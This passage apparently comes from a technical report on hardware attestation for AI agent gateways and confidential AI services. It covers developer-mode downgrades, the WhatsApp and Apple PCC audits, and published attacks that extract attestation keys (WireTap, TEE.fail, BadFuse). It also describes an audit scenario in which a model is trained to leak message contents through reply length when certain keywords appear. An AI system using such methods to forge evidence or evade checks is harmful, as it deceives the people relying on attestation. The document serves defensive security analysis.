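The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware, already includes the debug-status claim, `dbgstat`, in its profile of the token, ahead of the claims it calls optional. The sample TRACE record on PyPI has no such claim, and its platform name and measurement would be the same if the host had been free to debug the guest. Adding `dbgstat` to TRACE would help honest companies describe their systems, but the gateway's software would write the value, so the bank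 would still have to check the debug flag in the report that the processor signed.

### What a false result can cost

The most serious harm is probably the release of a secret, because nobody can undo it. For example, a key service like the one in Nvidia's design releases the decryption key for a model's weights after checking attestation. The service can encrypt that key with a public key contained in the attestation report. If it accepts a report from an emulator, the matching private key is in ordinary memory, so the emulator's owner can decrypt the weights and copy them.

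On AWS, a key policy can require an enclave to have a particular measurement. In debug mode, every enclave reports a measurement of all zeros, whatever program it runs. A developer testing in debug mode will find that the program's real measurement doesn't work, and may enter the zeros in the policy instead. If that policy reaches production, anyone in the company with permission to use the key can do so from any program started in a debug-mode enclave.

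False records do less immediate damage, and an auditor can easily miss them. Suppose the company runs 50 gateways and restarts one of them in developer mode after a repair. If the gateways share the work evenly, 2 percent of the records will have no hardware behind them. An auditor who examines 25 records at random has about a 60 percent chance of missing all the bad ones:

`0.98^25 ≈ 0.60`

The auditor would need to examine about 150 records to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Checking every record with a program makes more sense, since each check takes only milliseconds. Now that MCP is stateless, requests from one agent can also go to different servers. If each payment takes three calls, nearly 6 percent of payments would go through the misconfigured gateway at least once.

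A company might also count such records as proof of legal compliance. AgenTrust maps cMCP's records of each decision to Article 12 of the EU AI Act and its "TEE-backed cybersecurity controls" to Article 15, though this mapping is not a legal ruling. Even if the mapping is right, a gateway in developer mode would keep the records but have no TEE to support the Article 15 claim.

An attacker can also cause a downgrade. Anyone who controls the host may be able to hide the TPM or start the gateway on a machine without a TEE. Under the detection order documented in June, this would have been enough to move the gateway to software. The downgrade now also requires setting `CMCP_DEV_MODE=1`. This requirement protects against an outsider who can interfere with the hardware but can't change the gateway's environment. It doesn't protect the bank from the company, whose administrators can set the variable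 themselves.

Some downgrades will start as temporary fixes. If a firmware update breaks hardware detection on a Friday evening, the gateway will not start and the company's agents will stop paying suppliers. An engineer may set the variable to restore payments and plan to remove it on Monday. Every payment made over the weekend will then have a software-only record, including any that turn out to be fraudulent.

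A public log can make the confusion last longer. Nobody can remove an entry from TRACE's public registry, although in July Siddique still described connecting each record to a transparency log as work in progress. If a test gateway writes "amd-sev-snp" in the platform field and registers the record, the false platform name will stay in the registry. The company can publish a correction, but a bank that finds only the first entry may never see it. The registry could avoid this by requiring a valid hardware report before accepting a record that names a hardware platform.

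The mistake could also help the company in a dispute. If the company can't produce a hardware report for the €40,000 payment, it may say that the record came from a test and is unrelated to the real transfer. The bank can check whether the money moved, but it may have no good way to tell whether the company also ran a test at the same time.

### Keeping test evidence out of production

The simplest safeguard is for software to refuse to start in an unsafe setting unless someone explicitly chooses it. Ardur, another agent-governance project, adopted this rule after an audit. According to its *Known limitations* (2026), anyone who could reach two of its services over the network could previously create credentials or submit invented governance events. The service that issues credentials now won't start without a secret token of at least 32 bytes, unless the user turns off authentication with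 an option meant for local development.

Rules like this prevent many accidents with little burden on developers. The main drawback is that a hardware fault can stop the service, so a company should decide in advance how to respond. It could, for example, have a person approve payments until the hardware works again. That would be slower, but nobody would have to turn off the protection.

Sharif's draft of ATTP, a protocol for traffic between agents and web servers, is stricter. It has no insecure mode, and every request must carry a valid identity credential and a signature. Developers could still test with credentials made for that purpose, but production servers would need a way to identify and reject them. Agents could also meet these requirements without protected hardware.

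Labeling a receipt as a test helps only if the software checking it reads the label. *Proof · the evidence index*, a page from AgentGuard, which issues signed receipts for agents' actions, has a demonstration receipt marked `sandbox: true`. The receipt appears to pass verification with the result `ok: true`. When someone changes the amount from 14,250 cents to 1, the check reports an invalid signature. Both results are correct for a signature check, but a bank whose software reads only the `ok` value would accept a test receipt as a real one.

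Making developer-mode records a separate type is safer than adding a warning label to them. Each TRACE record already names the profile, or set of rules, it follows. If developer mode used a different profile name, a production verifier that recognized only the normal one would reject the record without having to look for a label. This would guard against honest mistakes, but a dishonest company could change the profile name before signing.

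Emulators need their own root certificates, which production verifiers should never trust. Secure Boot isn't attestation, but a failure there shows that a clear warning in a certificate isn't enough to keep test keys out of products. In 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key as the root key for Secure Boot, even though its certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". The private key had leaked, so an attacker who had it could get malicious startup software past Secure Boot on those machines.

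Developers can do some testing without a test root. Siddique notes that they need the right chip to produce a TDX or SEV-SNP quote but not to check one. A developer can save a genuine report from a rented machine and use it on a laptop to test a verifier that trusts only the real AMD or Intel root. The test has to supply the original nonce and date, or the report will look too old. This is safer than issuing test certificates, because a production verifier will reject the saved report as stale. Developers would still need an emulator to create many different reports, including some of the faulty ones.

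A software maker could also remove developer mode from its production release. The production and test versions would then have different measurements, so a bank that accepted only the production measurement would know that the running gateway had no developer mode. Developers would no longer be testing exactly the program that customers run, but they could make up for that with a final round of tests on real hardware.

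These measures all depend at least partly on the company or its suppliers, so the bank's best protection is its own list of what it accepts. For the payment case, it might accept only SEV-SNP and TDX, require a signed report with every record, trust only AMD's and Intel's roots, and require that debugging was off. It would reject anything else, so it wouldn't need to know how cMCP labels developer mode or whether a new emulator exists. The list also protects the bank from a dishonest company, as long as the bank reads the values from the signed report and not from the record.

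A strict list will exclude suppliers that can't get the right hardware. It doesn't have to make testing much harder, because developers can keep their laptops, emulators and debuggers, and the bank can offer a separate test service with looser rules. The bank should send its production checker a developer-mode record, an emulated TPM quote and a report with debugging enabled, and make sure it rejects all three. A laptop is enough to produce the first two, but the third needs a machine that allows debugging.

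## When can outsiders not check a genuine attestation?

Suppose the payment company sends the bank a fresh report from a real AMD processor with debugging off. The certificates, signature and firmware version all pass. The measurement in the report is a string of 96 hexadecimal characters, which the bank must compare with a reference value. Only the company can supply that value, and nobody outside the company can connect the string to any source code.

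This is an unverifiable attestation, meaning the evidence is genuine but an outsider can't judge it because something needed for the check is missing. It's still useful for detecting changes. If reports from June and August contain the same measurement, the company launched the same software both times, so it didn't replace that software after the fraud. But the bank can't tell whether the software enforces the €10,000 limit or approves every payment it receives, because software that never enforced the limit would also produce the same measurement each time.

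### What can be missing, and how to supply it

In the simplest case, outsiders cannot check a genuine attestation because the reference value has not been published. The gateway's publisher can fix this by listing the measurement and launch settings for every release in a transparency log. The settings are needed because the measurement on SEV-SNP covers the initial state of every virtual processor, so the same image produces different values with four processors and with eight.

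A reference value can also come from a machine instead of source code. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Trzupek, an executive at the certificate company DigiCert, proposes doing this for hospital scanners already in use by recording their measurements once, while they are in a known good state. Later checks show whether a scanner has changed since then. If someone tampered with it before the recording, the altered software becomes the reference. Trzupek also lists reference-value formats for model weights among the standards the industry still needs.

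Even with published source code, outsiders may be unable to calculate the measurement. Compiling the same source twice often produces different files, because build tools record details such as the time or the folder name, and any difference changes the hash. For a reproducible build, the publisher fixes the compiler version, the dependencies and these details, so anyone who follows the published build instructions gets an identical file. An auditor can then build the gateway from source, calculate the launch digest and compare it with the one in the attestation report. If the publisher wants to keep the source private, an independent laboratory can build the gateway under a confidentiality agreement and publish the measurement. The bank then has to trust the laboratory instead of the payment company.

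The measurement may also leave out something that controls the program. If the gateway reads its payment limit from a file after launch, the company can raise it from €10,000 to €10 million without changing the digest. The gateway can include such a file in its signed measurements, as cMCP does with its policy files. Some files, such as those with network addresses, have to differ between machines. For these, the measured software should accept only a short list of settings.

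A company that runs its own verifier can give the bank a favorable result without the evidence behind it. The background-check model solves this by giving the bank the raw report and letting it choose the verifier. The bank doesn't need to write its own, since open-source verifiers such as Veraison exist, but it still has to maintain the reference values and the appraisal policy.

Sometimes the verifier checks a report, issues a result and deletes the report. If a researcher later finds a flaw in one version of the gateway, the bank can't work out which payments went through that version. The bank should therefore keep its own copy of the report, the certificates, the revocation lists and the appraisal policy. Somebody also has to keep the software image, because otherwise the measurement is the hash of a file that no longer exists. Even a separate report for each of 10,000 calls a day would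 add up to only about 4 GB a year.

### The audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Two published audits of Meta's Private Processing show how these gaps arise in a large AI service. Meta built the service to run WhatsApp features such as message summaries without being able to read the messages. The phone sends encrypted messages to a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, and the virtual machine passes them to models on Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. The WhatsApp app verifies the attestation and refuses to connect if it fails.

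Meta commissioned both audits before the launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit by the security company Trail of Bits. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the design, infrastructure and code in February 2025. They had the source code and access to deployed machines. They treated Meta insiders with physical access as possible attackers, but didn't test physical attacks or review AMD's and Nvidia's firmware. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) covers 115 person-days of work by another security company, NCC Group.

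heise online's *Writing Help* puts the total at 49 vulnerabilities, 28 from Trail of Bits and 21 from NCC Group. The number of distinct problems is smaller, because some appear in both reports. These are the main attestation flaws that Hess and colleagues found and Meta then fixed:

| Flaw | What an insider could have done | What Meta changed |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine loaded a settings file after measurement | Run a hidden program inside it | Limited the file to a fixed set of variables with restricted values |
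| The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware | Add a fake device that reads and writes protected memory | Added the tables' digest to the launch measurement |
| The app trusted the firmware version stated in the report | Pass off old, compromised firmware as patched | Made the app compare the version with AMD's certificate |
| The report contained no nonce | Reuse one stolen key and its report indefinitely | Put a nonce from the phone in every report |
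| The app didn't check which transparency log listed the software | List a malicious image in an unmonitored test log | Made the app accept only named logs |
| The service started even if its check of the model files failed | Load files that appeared in no log | Made a failed check stop the startup |
| The model servers didn't check the GPU's attestation | Attach a GPU without confidential mode | Added the check before startup |

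The settings file could let malicious code run despite a correct measurement. The host gave the virtual machine an unmeasured disk image containing configuration files and certificates. One of its files set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, whoever sets the variable `LD_PRELOAD` can make a program load extra code of their choosing. In the auditors' scenario, a Meta engineer adds that variable and disguises the malicious code as a transparency proof named `evil.json`. The virtual machine copies the file along with the real proofs, runs the code with full privileges, and replaces the main service with a version that leaks users' messages. The phone still receives a valid report with the approved measurement.

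The host could also attack the guest through ACPI tables, which an operating system reads to learn which devices the machine has. These tables can contain small programs that run during startup. The auditors supplied a table for a fake device and confirmed that its program had written a marker value into the guest's memory. AMD's protection didn't stop this because the guest itself ran the program.

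Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 findings, partly fixed four, and left eight that the auditors rated low or informational. One of the eight concerns the digests of model weights and prompts. To calculate a digest for a folder, Meta's software hashed each file, put the hashes in order of file name, and hashed the result:

`folder digest = H(H(file_1) || H(file_2))`

The digest formula doesn't include the file names, so an insider can rename the files without changing the digest, as long as their order stays the same. The insider could take a file that reviewers ignored because nothing used it and give it the name of one that the service loads. Hess and colleagues recommend hashing an archive that includes the names. Meta replied that these folders contain no code and that its internal controls make the attack harder. The audit's executive summary calls this issue resolved, but its detailed fix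 review lists it as unresolved.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That seems overstated, because Meta fixed two of the eight high-severity findings only partly, and both limit what outsiders can check.

The app accepted reports from any genuine AMD chip, even one whose signing key attackers had extracted and published. Meta now lists a digest of each approved chip's certificate in an outside log. Researchers can search the log for chips whose keys are known to be stolen, but they can't confirm that the listed chips are intact or in Meta's buildings.

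Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the virtual machine images. At the time of the audit, Meta's developers compiled the bootloader by hand. The auditors describe how an engineer could alter it to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash when checking the files it loads. An ordinary computer could then find a malicious file that matches those 4 bytes in about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts. Meta would publish the altered bootloader's measurement as part of a normal release, and phones would accept it. Meta has since introduced automated builds from recorded source code, which make this attack much harder for a single engineer. Outsiders still couldn't rebuild the full images when the auditors finished in August 2025, and Trail of Bits described full reproducibility as a continuing challenge in April 2026.

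Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says that Meta releases binaries, revocation lists and the identities of approved machines to "eligible researchers". Meta keeps model weights and system prompts private, though their digests go into a log that Cloudflare operates. Cloudflare signs and timestamps each entry, but the log isn't a Merkle tree, so outsiders have to rely on Cloudflare for assurance that nobody has removed or rewritten entries.

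The private files can affect privacy even though, as Meta points out, they include no executable code. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to give much longer answers when a message contains certain keywords. An insider who watched the size of the encrypted replies could tell which requests contained those words. Meta considered the impact low and hadn't fixed this by the end of the review. Researchers could tell from a published digest that the model had changed, but not that it had been trained to answer those messages at greater length.

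Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that fully verifying the system would require open-source code and reproducible builds for every part of it. Until then, users have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behavior in the closed parts. They also have to trust Meta not to collude with Cloudflare or with Fastly, which hides users' network addresses from Meta. Both companies' contracts are with Meta, so users' main protection is the damage that exposed collusion would do to the two companies' reputations.

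The audits also covered the code at one point in time. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, so outsiders can't rely on the 2025 reports to assess the software running now.

### What outsiders can check in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's original promise to publish the software image of every production build and record it in a tamper-evident log. Users' devices send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software.

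Apple makes inspection easier than Meta, which gives access only to researchers it considers eligible. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can list the releases, check the log's consistency and download the binaries. They can also boot a release in a virtual machine, modify it and debug it. A researcher who finds a measurement in the log can therefore get the corresponding software and look for code that copies users' requests.

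Researchers have to do most of that work on compiled code. Apple provides source code only for certain security-critical components, according to its security guide's contents list, as reproduced by ConductAtlas. Researchers therefore can't rebuild the whole system from source, and a subtle backdoor is easier to miss in compiled code. The virtual machine also differs from a production server. It runs demonstration models, and AppleInsider reported that its software has "minor modifications" to run on a Mac.

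Outsiders depend on an auditor for some of the rest. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) comes with a report by Ernst & Young and covers the system that provisions PCC servers, from May 2025 to April 2026. These reports can give outsiders some confidence in Apple's procedures, but outsiders can't use them to check a particular server.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises to publish all the binaries there too and to keep a verifiable ledger of the hardware. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so compromising one vendor's root shouldn't be enough to fake it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential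 AI*, add that Google and Apple developed an open-source version of the software that runs the host machines.

At launch, outsiders could check less about the Google servers than about Apple's own. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview and promised research tools and access to live test servers. It scheduled the updated security guide and details of the research program for later in 2026. Until researchers have the tools, the claims about the Google servers rest mainly on Apple's and Google's own descriptions.

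With both WhatsApp and PCC, the operator also writes the software that checks the attestation. Meta hasn't published the WhatsApp app's source code, and Apple's devices run Apple's operating system. A researcher can reverse-engineer either, but an ordinary user has to trust that the check happens. The bank is in a better position because it can run its own checking software.

### Darkbloom's trust levels

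Darkbloom runs customers' AI requests on Macs that belong to other people, called providers. Its programming interface reports a `trust_level` for each provider, with three possible values:

| Label | What a customer might assume | How Darkbloom defines it |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | Nobody has checked this Mac | The Mac has no grant under the old system, but may have passed the current check |
| `self_signed` | The Mac has only an ordinary software signature | A key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, Apple's protected chip component, signs a statement, and the Mac answers regular challenges |
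| `hardware` | The Mac has the strongest protection available | The Mac passed an older check based on Apple's device-management system, which Darkbloom no longer uses |

No current provider receives the `hardware` label, so a customer who required it would reject every Mac in the service. A customer who found the label in an old record would learn nothing about current protection.

Darkbloom now uses App Attest, an Apple service that certifies that a key is held by a genuine copy of an app, to decide which Macs may serve requests. Darkbloom's coordinator, the server that distributes requests, requires a fresh signature from that key and an approved version of the provider software. It also confirms every five minutes that two of the Mac's built-in security features are still on. Providers that pass App Attest are labeled `self_signed`, a name that suggests a weaker check than the one they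 passed. The documentation warns that the label alone doesn't prove that a provider was recently challenged or is currently authorized, and directs customers to separate fields for the method and time of the check.

Those fields are better than the label, but the coordinator writes them, so the customer still relies on the operator's verifier. The program on the Mac also has to decrypt the request to run the model, and Darkbloom states that attestation doesn't prevent the Mac's owner from reading that program's data. A bank using such a service should base its rules on who signed what, for which software and how recently, and ignore the label.

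### Who should judge the evidence?

Checking attestation properly takes a lot of work. A bank with 200 business customers might need reference values for dozens of gateway releases, along with current firmware requirements and revocation lists from several chip makers. A commercial trust authority could do this work once for everyone. In the service Trzupek describes, the customer's machine sends its report to DigiCert, which checks the certificates, signature and measurements, then returns a signed token or certificate. An authority could also examine confidential code that a supplier wouldn't show the bank. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert already provides independent attestation beyond Google's own verification.

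The main objection is that this concentrates trust again. Attestation is supposed to let the bank check a claim without relying on the company that makes it, but a dominant authority is another company that everyone has to trust. If it makes a mistake or loses its signing key, every bank that relies on its results is exposed at once. The supplier would probably pay the fees, which gives the authority a reason to keep suppliers happy. In DigiCert's slides, the company's platform signs the model, manages the TEE, checks the evidence and issues the certificate, so one company would be judging an environment it also runs.

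cMCP's own lead, Siddique, concedes the point about concentration, although he proposes a commercial authority himself. He argues that an open record format keeps the authority optional and replaceable, and he leaves it to the wider community to decide whether such an authority should exist at all. His argument depends on banks receiving the raw evidence. If they get only the authority's token, they can't take the same report to a competitor or check it themselves.

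An authority's token is also limited by what the authority knows. In Trzupek's scheme, the device maker and the AI vendor provide the reference values. If DigiCert compares a measurement only with the vendor's own list, its token shows the bank that the vendor's software is unchanged, but not what that software does. To vouch for that, the authority would have to build the software from source or rely on someone independent who had.

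As a reasonable compromise, the bank could accept an authority's result for routine payments and check the raw report itself for large ones. Occasionally checking routine payments too would help it notice a careless authority. For the €40,000 transfer, the bank might ask two unrelated verifiers to judge the same report, which would add little work because the evidence is only a few kilobytes.

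## Can genuine hardware attestation be forged?

Every check described so far assumes that nobody can extract a processor's attestation key from the chip. With that key, the company could use any computer to write and sign a report containing the approved gateway's measurement and the hash of the company's own public key. Both of the bank's verifiers would accept the report. Researchers have obtained such keys from Intel and AMD server processors, in some cases with less than $1,000 of equipment.

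This is a bigger problem for trust records than for ordinary cloud privacy. A hospital that rents a protected virtual machine wants to hide patient data from the cloud provider. The provider could open the server, but it has little interest in one customer's files and a lot of business to lose. With trust records, the bank doubts the payment company, which may own the server, keep it in its own building, and profit from a false record. The bank can't tell from attestation whether the server is in a cloud provider's data center or the payment company's building. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation authenticates the platform but gives no details of the environment it operates in.

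### The published attacks

Most of a TEE's protected data sits in ordinary memory modules outside the processor, and the processor encrypts the data before sending it there. On current servers, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognize repeated values without breaking the encryption, and can sometimes work out a secret from them. Intel's older SGX for PCs didn't have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) attributes the change to the move to servers, where Intel wanted to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

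Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap only reads the traffic, while Battering RAM redirects it. TEE.fail extends WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports a fourth attack, BadFuse, carried out entirely in software.

| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Effect on attestation |
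|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Any machine can pose as genuine SGX hardware |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical, plus administrator rights | Under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory on both platforms | Puts SGX attestation keys within reach; an AMD guest altered after launch keeps its genuine report |
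| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | The key Intel certifies for a processor; a program's signing key on AMD | Forged SGX and TDX reports; a GPU report borrowed from another computer |
| BadFuse | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | Administrator control of the host and its firmware | None | The secret from which the chip derives its signing keys | Forged reports for any firmware version |

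Earlier work had put the cost of an interposer setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and think hobbyists could do the same. They extracted the Intel key from a machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the best status. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for programs running without any protection. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as up to date. The bank would catch such measurements by comparing them with a reference value, but a forger could just as easily write the approved measurement.

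The stolen Intel key also undermined the GPU evidence. Without an Nvidia key, Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI workloads unprotected while passing the check. Putting the GPU's random number in the CPU report, as Secret Network does, wouldn't stop this, because a forger who can sign the CPU report can put any number in it.

On AMD's newer Zen 5 processors, the team extracted a signing key that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, was using inside a protected virtual machine. This key belonged to a program and was not AMD's attestation key, but under key binding, a program's key might be enough for a forgery. The gateway's private key is also in guest memory, so someone who stole it could sign false records that passed the bank's checks until the report expired. The team attacked ECDSA signatures, whereas cMCP uses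 Ed25519, so the result may not carry over directly.

#### BadFuse and AMD's versioned keys

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a key stolen from old firmware would be useless after an update. Each layer of firmware has a security version from 0 to 255. The chip starts from a root seed and hashes it repeatedly until it reaches the installed version. In simplified form:

`seed_(v-1) = H(seed_v), where seed_255 = root seed`

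Firmware at version 8 receives seed_8. It can compute seed_7 and all lower seeds but not seed_9, because that would require reversing the hash function. If thieves break into version 8, AMD can release version 9, and the bank can refuse anything older.

Shen and Qin obtained the root seed, from which they could compute the seed for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released. They first loaded and ran their own firmware, a step they call MilanLaunchy, by exploiting a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021 in the Secure Processor's permanent startup code. The chip stores the root seed in fuses, tiny switches that can be set only once. AMD had blocked software from reading those fuses but not from writing to them, and write access was enough to reveal the seed.

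Installing current firmware doesn't solve the problem, because the owner can reinstall the old version, extract the seed, and update again. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on EPYC 7413 processors and claim it only for Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. A bank can recognize Milan reports by AMD's intermediate certificate for that processor family and reject them all.

#### Attacks that leave the key in place

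Other attacks exploit flaws in how the processor executes instructions. Shen and Qin describe CacheWarp, which returns parts of a guest's memory to an earlier state, and StackWarp, which can divert a program from its intended path. In principle, either could change a gateway's "deny" to "allow" without affecting its launch measurement, so a genuine report would accompany a false record. AMD has fixed such flaws with updates that raise the reported security version, so a bank that sets a minimum version can exclude vulnerable machines.

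### How the chip makers replied

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that physical interposers fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It didn't plan to assign either attack a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. It said an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks that redirect memory, like Battering RAM, but that mode doesn't protect against an interposer that only reads. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5 systems. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors.

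AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigation. However, in December 2025 it released firmware against another attack that required physical access, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also classes that attack as outside the threat model.

Nvidia's position is less clear. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) reports that Nvidia has claimed its confidential computing protects data even from people with physical access. Goodin also notes that chip makers promote TEEs for edge servers, which are often in shops, factories or branch offices where strangers and staff can reach them.

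Excluding physical attacks is defensible when the payment company rents its server from a large cloud provider, because the company can't reach the memory slots and the provider has no obvious reason to help it hide a €40,000 mistake. Intel advises relying parties to understand how well a platform is physically protected. When the company owns the server, the party the bank doubts has physical access to it. Since the chip makers exclude physical attacks, attestation from that machine doesn't protect the bank against a determined owner.

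The exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover BadFuse, since SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious administrator. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that firmware has prevented since 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that BadFuse required no action because it depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits flaws already disclosed. This reply is unconvincing because AMD introduced versioned keys so that a break-in on old firmware wouldn't compromise reports for new firmware, and BadFuse defeats that protection.

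### Recovering from a stolen key

The two main remedies are to revoke the chip's certificate and to update its firmware. Revocation works against any stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft and the chip maker publishes the revocation. A forger has an incentive to hide the theft, and nothing in a forged report shows who signed it. Sakurai (2026) also warns in *TEE Anchor* that vendors may take time to revoke a chip after someone reports it.

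A firmware update works when it fixes the flaw and creates a key the thief can't derive. For example, a flaw in AMD's microcode loader let an attacker with administrator rights load malicious microcode, so AMD issued new microcode along with firmware that lets a guest confirm the fix through its attestation report. The bank has to read the right field, though. For the physical attack that AMD fixed in December 2025, a bit in the report's platform information shows the fix, so a verifier that reads only version numbers might miss it.

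Updates are much less useful against the other attacks in the table. A new Intel key limits the damage from the old one, but an owner with an interposer can extract the new key the same way. On Milan, the thief can compute the new key without touching the machine again. The bank would need to reject the individual chip or, if it can't tell which chips are affected, the whole family.

#### Records from before the discovery

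Suppose the agent paid the supplier in October, and in December the bank learns that somebody has extracted the key from the company's processor. As with a stolen software key, the bank can't rule out that a record was backdated unless the record has an outside timestamp or a transparency-log entry from before the theft.

A timestamp or log entry from October has to cover the attestation report as well as the record, because someone with the stolen key could otherwise attach a new report to an old record. The bank can then accept the evidence if it knows the key was stolen after October, but often it won't know. The entry shows only that the record and report existed in October, and the company might already have been forging them by then. The date an attack was made public is a poor substitute for the date of the theft, because WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness that was in the hardware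 before anyone published them.

If the theft date is unknown, the bank should treat the old record like a software-only one and check it against other evidence, such as its own ledger or the supplier's invoice. If the bank has kept the attestation reports, it can use the chip identifiers in them to tell which records came from the affected processor. A company with 50 servers would then lose the hardware assurance for only one of them.

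### What a forgery costs

Copying a software key costs almost nothing. A forger needs considerably more to steal a hardware key, but can then use it far more widely:

| Stolen secret | What the forger needs | What the forger can sign | How the bank recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software signing key | Control of the process, or a copy of the key file | Any record in the company's name | Stops accepting the key |
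| A gateway's bound key in TEE memory | Physical access, control of the kernel, and under $1,000 of equipment | Any record in that gateway's name | Waits for the report to expire or rejects the key |
| Intel's certified key for one processor | The same | Reports for any program, produced on any computer | Rejects that chip |
| AMD's root seed for one Milan processor | Control of the host and its firmware | Reports for any program and firmware version | Rejects that chip or all Milan chips |

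When an interposer cost $170,000, the bank could reasonably argue that nobody would build one to cover up a €40,000 payment. That argument no longer works now that an interposer costs under $1,000. The cost per record is even lower, because the forger has to extract the key only once. If the company forged records for 10,000 calls a day and nobody noticed for six weeks, it would produce 420,000 false records for about a quarter of a cent each, not counting labor.

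Hardware attestation still protects much better than a software key against an outsider. Malware on the company's network can steal a software key within seconds, but it can't install an interposer. To attempt BadFuse, it would have to control a Milan server's firmware, and the bank can exclude Milan servers. For the owner, the hardware makes forgery modestly more expensive and means it takes some technical skill.

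### Evidence of who holds the machine

Since current processors can't keep out an owner with an interposer, several groups propose checking who has physical control of the machine. Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, uses each processor's unique identifier. The organization that manages a machine signs a certificate containing this identifier. The verifier performs the usual attestation checks, then compares the identifier in the vendor's evidence with the one in the certificate.

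This works even against a forger with a stolen attestation key, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. A report forged with a key from the company's own server will carry that server's identifier, which won't be on a cloud provider's list. In Sakurai's tests, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds. The organization can also revoke its certificate when it sells or retires a machine, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

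Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, an IETF draft by Intel employees, describe a similar signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, take a different approach called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which links the TEE's report to a TPM certified by the cloud provider. Sakurai compares the main options:

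| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Platforms | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud-provider key (VLEK) | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Apparently not open to other organizations |
| Intel POE | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Tied to Intel's identifiers and software |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA | A prototype, tested for CCA only in an emulator |
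| DCEA | A cloud provider, through a TPM | Protected virtual machines | A TPM quote takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and TPMs have flaws of their own |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations with a shared registry | Machines with a chip identifier | Members may have to witness a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry |

For trust records, the most important question is who signs the certificate. TEE Anchor and POE let any owner vouch for its machines, so the payment company could truthfully certify a server in its own basement. The bank should accept certificates only from organizations it would trust with the hardware, such as a cloud provider with no stake in the dispute. Even then, the certificate shows only that the provider registered the chip at some point, not where the chip is today, so the bank depends on the provider to revoke the certificate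 when the server leaves the building.

Someone could also extract a processor's key, sell the server to a data center, and keep forging reports after the new owner adds the chip to its list. Sakurai leaves compromised supply chains outside the threat model but suggests resetting a platform's secrets at deployment where the hardware allows it, as SGX does. Such a reset wouldn't help on a Milan processor if the previous owner had the root seed. BadFuse also weakens the case for relying on location, because a data-center employee with administrative access could carry it out without opening the server.

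### Second vendors and physical inspection

Apple requires at least two independent roots of trust for PCC on Google's servers. Requiring reports from two chip makers helps only if each report independently covers the component that matters. In the TEE.fail demonstration, evidence from Intel and Nvidia both passed, but the Nvidia report described a different computer, and the forged Intel report was the only thing connecting the two.

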